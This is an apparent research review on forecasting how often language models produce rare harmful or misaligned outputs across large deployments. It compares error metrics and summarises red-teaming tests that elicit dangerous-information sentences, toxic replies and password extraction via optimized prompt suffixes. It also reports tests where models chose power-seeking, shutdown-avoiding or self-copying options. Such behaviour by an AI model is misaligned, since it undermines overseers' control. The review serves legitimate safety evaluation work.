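Because of this difference, the plain error and the log error can rank two methods in opposite orders. In one test on groups of multiple-choice questions, the normal-distribution baseline of Jones and colleagues had the lower plain error (0.056 against 0.073), while the Gumbel-tail method had the lower log error (0.104 against 0.136). The baseline's forecasts were mostly too low and the Gumbel-tail method's were mostly too high, which may explain why the rankings differ.

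### Opposite biases, equal errors

The absolute log error drops the sign. Suppose the outcome is 0.01 in every deployment, and compare three forecasters.

| Forecasts | Average absolute log error | Average signed log error | Fraction of underestimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.001 | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Always 0.1 | 1 | +1 | 0% |
| 0.001 and 0.1 in turn | 1 | 0 | 50% |

Trusting the first forecaster would leave a developer unprepared every time, while trusting the second never would. The signed error, forecast minus outcome, distinguishes the two. But large signed errors can cancel and average to zero, as in the last row, so a tester also needs the absolute error.

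An average can also hide how the errors are spread. An average log error of 1 could mean that every forecast was wrong by a factor of ten, or that nine out of ten were exact and the other was wrong by a factor of ten billion.

### Why the median is the best forecast

A forecaster who knows the distribution of the deployment maximum minimizes the expected absolute log error by forecasting the median. Raising the forecast by a small amount on the log scale reduces the error by that amount if the maximum is above the forecast, and increases it by the same amount if the maximum is below. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the expected error as long as the maximum is more likely to be above it than below it, and the two chances are equal at the median.

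So the log error has the same target as the 50% benchmark of Jones and colleagues, about Q(1.44n). The median minimizes the expected absolute error on any scale, and taking logs does not change which value is the median, so the same forecast is best for p, log p and the elicitation score ψ. The three measures can still rank imperfect forecasts differently, as they did in the multiple-choice test.

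### The best forecast still misses

Because the maximum is random, the average error has a floor above zero. On an exponential tail with scale σ, the maximum of a large deployment is Q(n) + σG, where G has the standard Gumbel distribution, with P(G ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x)). For a forecast that is c × σ above Q(n), the average absolute error in units of σ is

E|G − c| = 0.577 − c + 2 ∫ exp(−e^(−x)) dx, integrating from −∞ to c

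Here 0.577 is the mean of G. The formula holds because |G − c| equals G − c plus twice the amount by which G falls below c (zero if G is above c), and the integral is the average of that amount. When c is the median of G, which is −log(log 2), or 0.367, the integral is 0.379 and the average error is 0.97σ.

The average absolute error changes very little near its minimum. It is 0.98σ for forecasts of the mean of the maximum and 1.02σ for forecasts of Q(n). These errors differ by only a few percent, although the two targets give quite different fractions of underestimates (43% and 63%). The absolute error is therefore a poor way to find out which target a method forecasts.

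### The same error at different probabilities

The floor of 0.97σ is in units of ψ, and the conversion to log error depends on the probability. Since ψ = −log(−log p), lowering ψ by Δ multiplies −log p by e^Δ. The log error is then

|log₁₀ p| × (e^Δ − 1)

or roughly Δ × |log₁₀ p| when Δ is small. A forecast that is 0.1 too low in ψ has a log error of 0.03 if the outcome is 0.5, 0.21 if it is 0.01, and 0.63 if it is one in a million.

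The floor grows in the same way. The table shows the average log error of a forecaster who knows the distribution exactly and forecasts the median. It uses σ = 0.2, as in the earlier line with a slope of −5.

| One-in-n level, as a probability | Lowest possible average log error | Equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| One in a million | 1.0 | 10 |
| One in a trillion | 2.0 | about 100 |

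A log error of 1 would be bad in the second row but perfect in the third, so averages for different behaviours are hard to compare. The Gumbel-tail method's average was 1.7 for specific harmful outputs and 0.06 for misaligned answers to single multiple-choice questions. The harmful outputs had much smaller probabilities, so the gap does not show that they were harder to forecast.

Likely behaviours also leave less room for overestimates, because no forecast can exceed 1. If the outcome is 0.9, the largest possible overestimate has a log error of 0.05. Always forecasting 1 would therefore give a very low average error on such behaviours.

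A tester could instead report errors in ψ, divided by the local slope of the tail, as Schwarzer and Niekum do. On an exponential tail, this puts the floor at 0.97 for every behaviour. However, ψ stretches the scale near 1. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 changes ψ by 2.3, while going from one in ten million to one in a million changes it by only 0.15. The simplest safe comparison is between two methods on the same deployments.

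### When underestimates cost more

The absolute log error charges the same price for a forecast that is ten times too low and one that is ten times too high. A developer may not agree with that price. Suppose each unit of log error costs w times as much when the forecast is too low. Raising the forecast slightly now saves w if the maximum is above it and costs 1 if the maximum is below it. The two balance when

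P(maximum < forecast) = w/(w + 1)

If underestimates cost nine times as much, the best forecast is the 90th percentile of the maximum. The chance that the maximum stays below Q(h) is about e^(−n/h), so the corresponding level is

h = n / log(1 + 1/w)

which is very close to (w + ½)n. For w = 9 it is 9.5n, so a developer planning for 100,000 queries would forecast the one-in-950,000 level. In the earlier example, where the one-in-100,000 level was 5.0%, the median of the maximum is 6.2% and the 90th percentile is 14.8%. With a weight of 99, the forecast rises to 30%.

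This caution reduces accuracy. On an exponential tail, forecasting the 90th percentile nearly doubles the average unweighted error, from 0.97σ to 1.88σ. If a tester ranks methods by absolute log error, a method designed for a developer with these costs will look worse than one that ignores them, so the costs need to be settled before the methods are compared.

### Losses for rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024) used a different loss for a related problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated the chance that a random input makes a small language model output a particular token, choosing tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the reference probabilities by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. The methods they tested could run the model only about 65,000 times.

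They scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

r − log r − 1

It is zero when the estimate is exact. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. For a factor of 100, the losses are 94 and 3.6. (A blog post by ARC, the research group behind the paper, has the ratio the other way up, which would make overestimates the more expensive error.)

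Wu and Hilton give two reasons for their choice. The loss depends only on the ratio, so the most probable tokens don't dominate the average the way they would with squared error. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the probability they believe.

Squared log error meets the first requirement but not the second. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event's probability is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in 100 million. The overall chance of the event is then about one in 20,000. But the forecast that minimizes expected squared log error is one in a million, the average on a log scale, which is 50 times too low. This is a strong objection when the target is the chance of an event, as it was for Wu and Hilton. It matters less for a deployment maximum, where a developer may want the median or a high percentile rather than the mean.

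Wu and Hilton also tried squared log error and found qualitatively identical results. But many of their estimates were zero, which makes both losses infinite, so before scoring they fitted a curve to improve each method's estimates. The fit used the known answers for other tokens and may have removed much of each method's systematic bias.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer would not have those answers. On the same benchmark, without the fitted curve, the choice of loss changed the ranking of the methods. Their own sampling method had lower squared log error than an older extrapolation method for all three models. The extrapolation method did better on Itakura–Saito loss because it tended to overestimate, and this loss penalizes underestimates more heavily.

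They propose a loss with an adjustable asymmetry α:

∫ (t − truth)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrating from the truth to the estimate

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With ε = 0, setting α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss and α = 0 gives half the squared error. At α = 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor give the same loss. The table lists the settings Parulekar and Liu suggest, with the ratio between the penalties for underestimation and overestimation that each implies when ε is negligible.

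| Use | α | Cost of a tenfold underestimate, relative to a tenfold overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing methods | 1.5 | 1 |
| Product safety oversight | 1.7 to 2.2 | 1.9 to 8.9 |
| Stress tests of the deep tail | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1 to 22 |
| Catastrophic-risk audit | 3 to 6 | 100 to 350,000 |

The last range is so wide that two auditors could both follow the advice and reach opposite conclusions about the same methods.

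Raising α is also not equivalent to raising w. When the outcome is random, forecasting the mean outcome minimizes the expected value of this loss for every α. A larger α penalizes low forecasts more heavily, but it gives a forecaster who knows the distribution no reason to change the forecast. Parulekar and Liu then multiply each loss by a power of the true probability, so that rare and common events count equally. When the outcome is random, this weight can shift the best forecast away from the mean, though at α = 2 the standard weight is 1 and the mean is still the best forecast.

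For the earlier deployment of 100,000 queries, the losses lead to these forecasts:

| Loss | Best forecast of the maximum | Fraction of underestimates |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error in p, log p or ψ | 6.2% | 50% |
| Squared error in log p | 6.4% | 48% |
| Squared error in ψ | 6.9% | 43% |
| Itakura–Saito | 7.9% | 36% |
| Absolute error, underestimates cost nine times as much | 14.8% | 10% |

The first four are close together here, but they differ much more when the probabilities are small. With the same σ and a one-in-n level of one in a million, the median of the maximum is 0.0000027 and the mean is 0.00023, almost 90 times higher. Only 8% of maxima exceed that mean. A forecaster who minimized the Itakura–Saito loss would be nearly as cautious as one who deliberately set w to 11.

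Errors in the reference values raise the error floor further. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, the 4.3 billion samples contain only about four occurrences, and Parulekar and Liu put the relative standard error at 48%. They also allow a tester to give rarer events more weight, but the reference values for those events are the least reliable.

### Tails that no score can tell apart

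A low log error at one deployment size does not show that the forecaster's tail is accurate further out. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that scoring functions in general have this limitation, for properties including the shape parameter γ (for heavy tails) and the upper limit of a distribution.

Two forecast distributions can have very different values of γ and almost identical expected scores under any proper scoring rule. Mixing a small share λ of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true one gives a forecast with the heavier tail's γ, however small λ is, because the heavier part dominates far enough into the tail. But the forecast's expected score differs from that of the true distribution by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a constant, and this bound goes to zero as λ shrinks.

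As an illustration, suppose scores are exponential, and a forecaster wrongly assigns one millionth of the cases to a Pareto distribution with exponent 2.

| Level | True value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| One in a billion | 20.7 | 31.6 |
| One in a trillion | 27.6 | 1,000 |

Tests on deployments of 100,000 would almost never reveal the mistake.

Asking forecasters for γ alone doesn't help, because Brehmer and Strokorb show that no loss function has its lowest expected value exactly when the forecaster reports the right γ. Allen and colleagues strengthen the result about whole distributions. They see little use for proper scoring rules here, since a score that only separated correct tails from incorrect ones could not rank two forecasters who were both wrong.

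Medians and other percentiles are easier to score, because the expected absolute error, weighted if necessary, is lowest when the forecast equals the true percentile. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that γ is often only a means of estimating a high percentile. A tester can therefore use log error to compare forecasts of the maximum at the deployment sizes in the test, given enough deployments. Even for a perfect forecaster on an exponential tail, the average error over 20 independent deployments has a standard error of about 20% of the floor, so a 10% difference between two methods could easily be chance.

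## What have tests on language models found?

Jones and colleagues found that the Gumbel-tail method usually forecast too high when a language model had written the queries. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the same method on prompts from real users and found that it forecast too low for at least some deployment sizes in all eleven models they tested.

### A test with known answers

The main test by Jones and colleagues concerned misuse. They chose 19 target outputs, each a sentence that reveals information about a dangerous chemical or biological agent. For each target, they generated 100,000 queries that might draw the information out of another model, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse harmful requests. They discarded queries that contained the target's keyword, the word that carries the dangerous information, because an attacker who needs the information would not yet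 know that word.

They then measured how likely each query was to succeed against four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two corresponding base models. In most of the experiments, a query succeeded if the model produced the exact target sentence, or the keyword after the words that precede it in that sentence.

Because every query had been scored, the researchers could test forecasts against known answers. They used non-overlapping sets of 100 to 1,000 queries for evaluation and 10,000 to 90,000 for deployment, so the deployment ratio R ranged from 10 to 900.

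The Gumbel-tail method had an average absolute log error of 1.7, a factor of about 50. The baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the elicitation scores, had an average absolute log error of 2.4, a factor of about 250. (Jones and colleagues call this baseline "log-normal" because it amounts to fitting a lognormal distribution to −log p.) The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, whose underestimates also tended to be larger.

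The Gumbel-tail method's errors varied widely around their average of 1.7 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the outcome 72% of the time. Those forecasts can contribute at most 0.72 to the average, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Jones and colleagues quote a success rate of 86% in their introduction and in a public summary, but that figure covers only forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

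### Why a fit to every score falls short

The baseline estimates a mean and a standard deviation, and nearly all the information about both comes from ordinary queries. In an evaluation of 1,000 queries, the ten riskiest are 1% of the data. The spread among the safest queries also affects the forecast, although it may be unrelated to how risk grows among the riskiest. If the upper tail is heavier than a normal tail, the fitted curve falls too fast and the forecast is too low. More data would not fix this, because the error comes from the assumed shape of the distribution.

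Suppose that elicitation scores follow a Gumbel distribution with σ = 0.2, and that one query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability above 10%. A forecaster with unlimited data fits a normal distribution with the correct mean and standard deviation. The fitted distribution puts the one-in-10,000 level at 0.7% instead of 10%, a log error of 1.2.

The same fit does far worse at estimating the fraction of queries that exceed 10%. The true fraction is one in 10,000, but the fitted normal curve gives about one in 120 billion, a log error of 7.1.

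Both errors come from the same gap between two curves. The gap is 3.9 local slopes along the score axis, which becomes a moderate error in the forecast probability. It is much larger along the survival axis. Moving 3.9 slopes changes the survival value by a factor of 48 even on an exponential tail, and a normal tail gets steeper further out.

Jones and colleagues saw this effect when they forecast the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. They used the keyword probabilities, with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, and drew 1,000 random evaluation sets for each target. They made a forecast only if the share of queries above the threshold was smaller than 1/m, so that the evaluation set should contain, on average, less than one such query. The average log error was 0.80 for the Gumbel-tail method and 3.66 for the baseline, which correspond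 to errors by factors of about 6 and more than 4,000.

The researchers also averaged the forecasts from the different evaluation sets, on a log scale, before comparing them with the truth. This cut the Gumbel-tail method's error to 0.38 but the baseline's only to 3.45. About half of the Gumbel-tail error was therefore chance variation between evaluations, which averaging removes, while almost all of the baseline's error was systematic. A developer with only one evaluation set can't average forecasts this way and has to expect the larger error found without averaging.

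The table gives the average absolute log errors from the main experiments.

| Behaviour | Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Normal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful sentence | Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Keyword of that sentence | Behaviour frequency | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Exact harmful sentence | Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned answer | Highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
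| Misaligned answer | Behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

To measure the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure, Jones and colleagues simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the pools of 100,000. They note that the "true" risks for the largest deployments are slightly too low, because a simulated deployment can't contain a query riskier than the riskiest in its pool.

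### Counting harmful replies

The probability of one exact sentence leaves out every other way of giving the same information. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling whole replies and counting how many contained the keyword. They used 10,000 queries and took 100 replies per query, or 500 for targets where fewer than ten queries had produced any success. To focus on cases where a forecast would be useful, they kept only targets for which no query in a small initial sample had succeeded half the time.

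Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability had an average log error of 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest probability in the evaluation as the forecast gave an error of 0.47. The baseline couldn't be part of this comparison because too many queries had no successes.

Some deployments contained a query that succeeded more than half the time even though no evaluation query had. The Gumbel-tail method forecast a probability above one half in 75% of these cases. Using the evaluation maximum as the forecast would have missed all of them by definition. The test covered deployments of at most 10,000 queries.

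### Misaligned answers

Jones and colleagues also tested whether some ordinary system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would make the model choose a misaligned action without an attacker involved. They generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then put 107 two-option questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet under these prompts. In each question, one option had the model seek power, protect itself from shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model picked that option.

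The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low in 24% of cases, which is even further below the 63% expected of a perfect forecast of Q(n) than in the misuse test. In the settings with 100 or 200 evaluation prompts, the baseline was too low in 89% to 95% of cases. When the researchers combined the answers to groups of ten questions into one score, the Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low in 22% of cases and the baseline in 80%.

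The log error of 0.06 makes these forecasts look more accurate than they would be in use, because it covers every question, including those where some evaluation prompt had already made the model prefer the misaligned option. On the questions where none had, the error was 0.19 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.28 for the baseline. The method still beat the baseline, but by a smaller ratio, and it was typically off by a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.15.

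Jones and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts could guide a decision. An evaluator with a fixed budget could generate attacks with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 10 to 100 times fewer with the more expensive Sonnet. Across 223 settings, choosing by forecast identified the model that found the riskier query 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time. The forecasts in this test had a slight overestimate that grew with the length of the extrapolation.

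### Eleven models and real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum did not repeat the misuse experiment, because that would have meant releasing potentially dangerous material. They instead used 85,601 distinct English prompts labelled toxic in the WildChat dataset. They computed the risk score from the probability that a model's reply begins with a word on a list of offensive words. They tested six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion.

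Each forecast used 44 evaluation prompts. For every model and deployment size, the researchers drew 200 random pairs of evaluation and deployment sets and took the median error. The table shows how many times higher the actual maximum was than the forecast, at the deployment size where each model's median underestimate was largest.

| Qwen3 model | Shortfall | Gemma 3 model | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
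| 0.6B | 8 times | 270M | 55 times |
| 1.7B | 46 times | 1B | 5 times |
| 4B | 26 times | 4B | 34 times |
| 8B | 26 times | 12B | 160 times |
| 14B | 28 times | 27B | 246 times |
| 32B | 19 times | | |

The middle value is 28, a log error of about 1.4. The shortfall did not rise or fall steadily with model size in either family, so these results are not evidence that larger models are easier or harder to forecast.

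The table uses each model's worst deployment size, so it overstates the typical shortfall and does not show that the forecasts were too low at every size. But for every model, the median over 200 draws was too low by a factor of five or more at some size, which chance is unlikely to explain.

Schwarzer and Niekum also found the shortfall in an experiment with larger samples from WildChat. They used 250 evaluation prompts and 2,050 deployment prompts, and fitted the line to the 50 highest scores instead of ten. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the riskiest deployment prompt had a 3.2% chance of producing an offensive first word, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. The shortfall was larger in eight of the 40 sets of prompts they held out for testing.

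### Why the signs differ

Part of the difference comes from how the two papers summarize their results. The 34% from Jones and colleagues covers all their settings, while Schwarzer and Niekum report the result at the worst deployment size for each model. A method could overestimate in most settings and still underestimate badly in some. Even so, a median underestimate by a factor of 246 is hard to reconcile with a method that tends to overestimate.

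Fitting the line to ten scores can't explain why the forecasts on toxic prompts were too low, because at k = 10 the rank term raises the forecast on average. The share of the evaluation that the ten scores represent did differ. Ten out of 44 is the top 23%, while ten out of 1,000 is the top 1%. A line through the top 23% is fitted to fairly ordinary prompts, and the tail can change shape more between those prompts and the deployment maximum.

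Changing k can also raise or lower the error. Schwarzer and Niekum varied k for two other WildChat scores at a deployment ratio of 10. For reply length, the average error fell as k grew, reaching −1.51 local slopes at k = 500. For the average improbability of the reply's tokens, the average error rose from +1.13 at k = 10 to +6.65 at k = 500. They attribute that rise to curvature, since a line through more scores covers a longer stretch of the tail.

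The source of the prompts probably matters more. Jones and colleagues drew all the queries for a target from one model with one set of instructions, which should make them fairly alike. Their system prompts varied more but were spread evenly across 21 fields, 15 tones and nine styles of prompt, with 35 prompts for each combination. An evaluation of 100 such prompts has less than a 1% chance of missing a particular field. Real users' prompts aren't balanced like this, and a few unusual ones may be far riskier than the rest.

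Forecasts from real prompts can also be too high. In Schwarzer and Niekum's WildChat experiment, the average forecast was too high for four of the five scores. For the score based on offensive first words, they also varied the evaluation size while keeping the model, the pool of prompts, the method, R = 10 and k = 10 the same. The average error changed sign, from −2.53 local slopes with 1,000 prompts to +0.35 with 5,000 and +3.38 with 25,000.

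A rare kind of prompt could produce this pattern. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 is of a high-scoring kind. An evaluation of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 10,000 has an 86% chance of containing at least one, so the forecast will usually be too low. An evaluation of 25,000 prompts contains about five. The top ten scores then come from a mix of these five and ordinary prompts, which makes the fitted line too steep and the forecast too high.

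A single smooth tail could do the same if it first became heavier and then levelled off towards an upper limit. Schwarzer and Niekum favour levelling off as the explanation for the overshoot in the larger evaluations, but they did not trace the shortfall in the eleven-model test to particular prompts. Average errors can't distinguish between the two explanations. It would be more informative to check which prompts ranked highest in each deployment and whether the evaluation included similar ones.

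The password experiment shows how large the effect can be when an evaluation misses a rare kind of prompt, because the researchers added that kind themselves. About 0.3% of the prompts ended in text that an algorithm had optimized to extract the password. An evaluation of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. In a version with stricter instructions to the model, the root-mean-square error for one password was 5.3 orders of magnitude over 200 random splits. This supports the occupancy explanation as a mechanism, but doesn't show how often real deployments behave this way.

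Neither paper separates the effects, which would require scoring generated queries and real prompts on the same model, for the same behaviour, with the same m and n. On current evidence, the low forecasts are more likely to come from tail shape and rare kinds of prompt than from the fitting procedure.

### New wordings of familiar requests

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a test that measures harm more directly. The researchers started with 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark and used another language model to judge whether each reply was harmful. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply per request, always choosing the most probable next token, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply. When it gave 10,000 random replies per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. This supports the premise that requests that look safe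 in a short test often have a small but real elicitation probability.

That probability also depends heavily on wording. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 was about five in a trillion with the original wording and 0.15% with the riskiest of 25 paraphrases. The researchers estimated such small probabilities with importance sampling, a method that makes harmful replies more common in the sample and then corrects the estimate to account for this.

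For the forecast, they randomly split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests, with 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. They estimated the chance that the riskiest of n new queries would exceed a threshold τ as

1 − F(τ)^n

where F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ. This is the exact formula for independent queries, with the observed share in place of the true one. The paper presents the results as a plot and describes the approximation as reliable across thresholds, without giving a log error or a fraction of underestimates.

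This test was easier than the others because the deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set. The formula can work well for thresholds within the range of the evaluation scores, but the method doesn't fit a tail. Above the highest evaluation score, F(τ) is 1, so the forecast chance of a riskier query is zero, even though the riskiest of all 7,725 queries has a 70% chance of being in the deployment set.

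The queries were also less new than "unseen" suggests. If paraphrases were assigned to the two sets at random in those proportions, the chance that all 25 paraphrases of a given request went to the deployment set was only about 1 in 7,500. Every request in deployment therefore almost certainly also appeared in the evaluation in other words. This made it practically impossible for the evaluation to miss a kind of request entirely, which is the most likely cause of a severe underestimate.

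### Limits the tests share

All three papers measure stand-ins for harm. A reply can contain a dangerous keyword and still be useless to an attacker, and a model can give dangerous information without using the expected sentence. As Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge, an offensive first word reveals little about the rest of the reply. A judge model can assess whole replies, but it also makes mistakes. A forecast can therefore be accurate for any of these measures and still predict real harm poorly.

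Most of the prompts were synthetic. The real ones came from a single collection, and the eleven-model test used only those marked as toxic. The tests also used single replies from models released in 2024 and 2025, without a reasoning stage, so they do not show how well the forecasts work for agents that take many steps.

In the main tests, the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same pool. In the password experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum also tried drawing the evaluation prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others. This raised the forecast's average squared error from 3.08 to 13.83. Attackers who adapt to a model could create a similar mismatch, and the developer would not know its size in advance.

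Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability for deployments at most 900 times as large as the evaluation set. They chose deployments small enough to score in full, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require generating and scoring about a billion queries. A deployment of that size would be a million times as large as an evaluation set of 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to such deployments, but their experiments don't test this.

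Developers can check forecasts against real use after release, at least for behaviours common enough to count. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) does this for several GPT-5 models, forecasting the rates of various kinds of misbehaviour rather than the risk of the worst query. The method has a new model continue conversations that users had with earlier ones. In one comparison, its forecasts were more accurate than the previous model's observed rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. The paper traces the errors to changes in what users ask and to differences between the simulation and the live product. Neither is present in a test that randomly splits one pool of queries.

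## How do the evaluation size and the deployment size change the bias?

In the tests by Jones and colleagues, a larger evaluation made the Gumbel-tail method more accurate and less prone to forecast too high. A larger deployment made it more prone to forecast too high, though this trend was less regular. For an exponential tail, theory predicts both trends from the deployment ratio R.

### More evaluation queries

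For the exact harmful sentences, the average absolute log errors at three of the nine deployment sizes were:

| Method | m | n = 10,000 | n = 50,000 | n = 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-tail | 100 | 2.15 | 2.20 | 1.33 |
| Gumbel-tail | 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.21 |
| Normal baseline | 100 | 2.10 | 2.25 | 2.77 |
| Normal baseline | 1,000 | 2.03 | 2.26 | 2.51 |

At n = 10,000, using ten times as many evaluation queries cut the Gumbel-tail error from a factor of about 140 to about 19. The baseline barely improved, because most of its error comes from assuming a normal shape.

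Jones and colleagues conjecture that a larger evaluation helps because its highest scores are more likely to lie in the extreme tail. But in each column of the table, a larger m also means a shorter extrapolation. In settings where the ratio R was about 100, the error was 2.15 with 100 evaluation queries, 1.84 with 200, 1.71 with 500 and 1.21 with 1,000 (where R was 90), so extra data seems to have helped even at a nearly constant ratio. Part of this gain may come from the larger deployments, because they contain riskier queries and the same error in ψ is a smaller log error when the probability is higher.

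The forecasts of behaviour frequency improved much less. As m rose from 100 to 1,000, the Gumbel-tail error fell only from 0.84 to 0.76, and the baseline's rose from 3.31 to 4.04. These forecasts covered only behaviours rarer than one query in m, so the baseline's error rose because the targets became rarer as the evaluation grew.

### Larger deployments

For the misaligned answers to single questions, Jones and colleagues also broke down the fraction of underestimates. For the Gumbel-tail method, it was:

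| m | n = 10,000 | n = 50,000 | n = 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.6% | 19.3% | 17.4% |
| 200 | 32.1% | 17.4% | 15.6% |
| 500 | 32.2% | 21.1% | 17.4% |
| 1,000 | 34.6% | 22.0% | 28.4% |

In every row, the fraction is lower at n = 90,000 than at n = 10,000, so the forecasts moved further from the 63% expected of a perfect forecast of Q(n). The trend is uneven, as the bottom row shows. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one score, the fraction at m = 100 varied between 14% and 21% with no trend.

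The largest deployments also provide the least evidence, because each pool of prompts is only large enough for one of them. With about a hundred questions, each figure in the last column has a standard error of around four percentage points. The fall from 34.6% to 28.4% could easily be chance, but the fall from 26.6% to 17.4% is harder to attribute to chance. The four rows are not independent evidence, because their deployment sets at n = 90,000 contain mostly the same prompts.

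The log errors for the harmful sentences don't follow a steady trend either. Jones and colleagues write that both methods get worse as n grows, and that the Gumbel-tail method does so more gradually. Averaged over the four evaluation sizes, the Gumbel-tail method's error rose from 1.66 at n = 10,000 to 1.82 at n = 60,000, but then fell to 1.28 at n = 90,000. The average at n = 90,000 may cover fewer targets, because any target that lost more than a tenth of its queries to the keyword filter had too few left for a deployment of that size.

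Forecasts of the aggregate risk extend to larger deployments, up to n = 500,000 with m = 1,000. The error rose from 1.14 at n = 10,000 to 1.34 at n = 100,000, then only to 1.36. This levelling off is weak evidence about long extrapolations, because the simulated deployments with n above 100,000 contained no new extremes.

### How the average error grows with the ratio

On an exponential tail, the average error of the Gumbel-tail method depends on m and n only through their ratio, once the evaluation is large. For ten fitted scores, Schwarzer and Niekum calculated it as

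mean error = 0.318 log R + 0.061

in units of the local slope, measured against the deployment maximum. The error grows with R because the fitted line is too steep on average.

A mean error of 1.53 makes the average forecast right for a deployment e^1.53, or 4.6, times too large.

| R | Mean error | Deployment that the average forecast fits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.79 | 2.2n |
| 20 | +1.01 | 2.8n |
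| 100 | +1.53 | 4.6n |
| 1,000 | +2.26 | 9.6n |

The multiplier is roughly the cube root of R. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and forecasts for 100,000 gets, on average, a forecast suited to 460,000 queries.

Changing the number of fitted scores, k, changes the slope of the mean error, which is still a straight line in log R. From k = 5 upwards, fitting more scores lowers the error at any given R. Across the settings that Schwarzer and Niekum computed, the mean error ranges from +3.11 (k = 5, R = 1,000) down to −0.07 (k = 50, R = 2). For k up to 17, it is positive whenever the deployment is larger than the evaluation. At R = 10, it is negative when k is 79 or more. Their WildChat data include one good match to this prediction, for reply length, where the measured error at R = 10 changed sign near k = 80.

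If the tail bends, even a forecaster who knows Q(100) and Q(1,000) exactly will make an error by extending a straight line through them. This error can go in either direction, and it also grows with the ratio.

| Level forecast | Normal scores: forecast minus true level | Pareto scores, exponent 2: forecast as a share of true level |
|---|---|---|
| Q(10,000) | +0.14 | 53% |
| Q(100,000) | +0.35 | 24% |
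| Q(1,000,000) | +0.63 | 10% |

Longer forecasts are therefore more biased on both tails, upwards on one and downwards on the other. In the tests on misaligned answers, the falling fraction of underestimates is consistent with both the rank term and a tail lighter than exponential, and the breakdown by m and n is not enough to distinguish them.

### How much a forecast from ten scores varies

A single forecast can be far from the average. To see how much of this variation is unavoidable, suppose the tail is exactly exponential with scale σ, and the forecaster uses the scores efficiently instead of drawing the Gumbel-tail line.

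The k-th highest of the m evaluation scores, x_k, estimates Q(m/k), with a standard deviation of about σ/√k. The amounts by which the higher scores exceed x_k are themselves exponential with mean σ. Their average σ̂ therefore estimates σ, again with a standard deviation of about σ/√k. Between Q(m/k) and Q(n), the tail rises by σ log(kn/m), so the forecast is

x_k + σ̂ log(kn/m)

The two estimates are independent, so their variances add. The first contributes σ²/k, and the second contributes σ²/k multiplied by the square of log(kn/m). The standard deviation of the forecast is therefore about

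σ √{(1 + log²(kn/m))/k}

If we replace the logarithms in this calculation with exact sums and add the variance of the deployment maximum, we get the mean square error of 5.5 for the least-variance forecast in the password example.

For k = 10, m = 1,000 and n = 100,000, the forecast's standard deviation is 2.2σ. The true rise from Q(1,000) to Q(100,000) is 4.6σ, so the typical error is almost half the rise being forecast. On the earlier line with σ = 0.2 and a one-in-100,000 level of 5.0%, forecasts one standard deviation either side of the truth would be 0.9% and 15%.

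| R | True rise from Q(m) to Q(n) | Standard deviation, k = 10 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3σ | 1.5σ | 0.9σ | 0.7σ |
| 100 | 4.6σ | 2.2σ | 1.2σ | 0.9σ |
| 1,000 | 6.9σ | 2.9σ | 1.5σ | 1.2σ |

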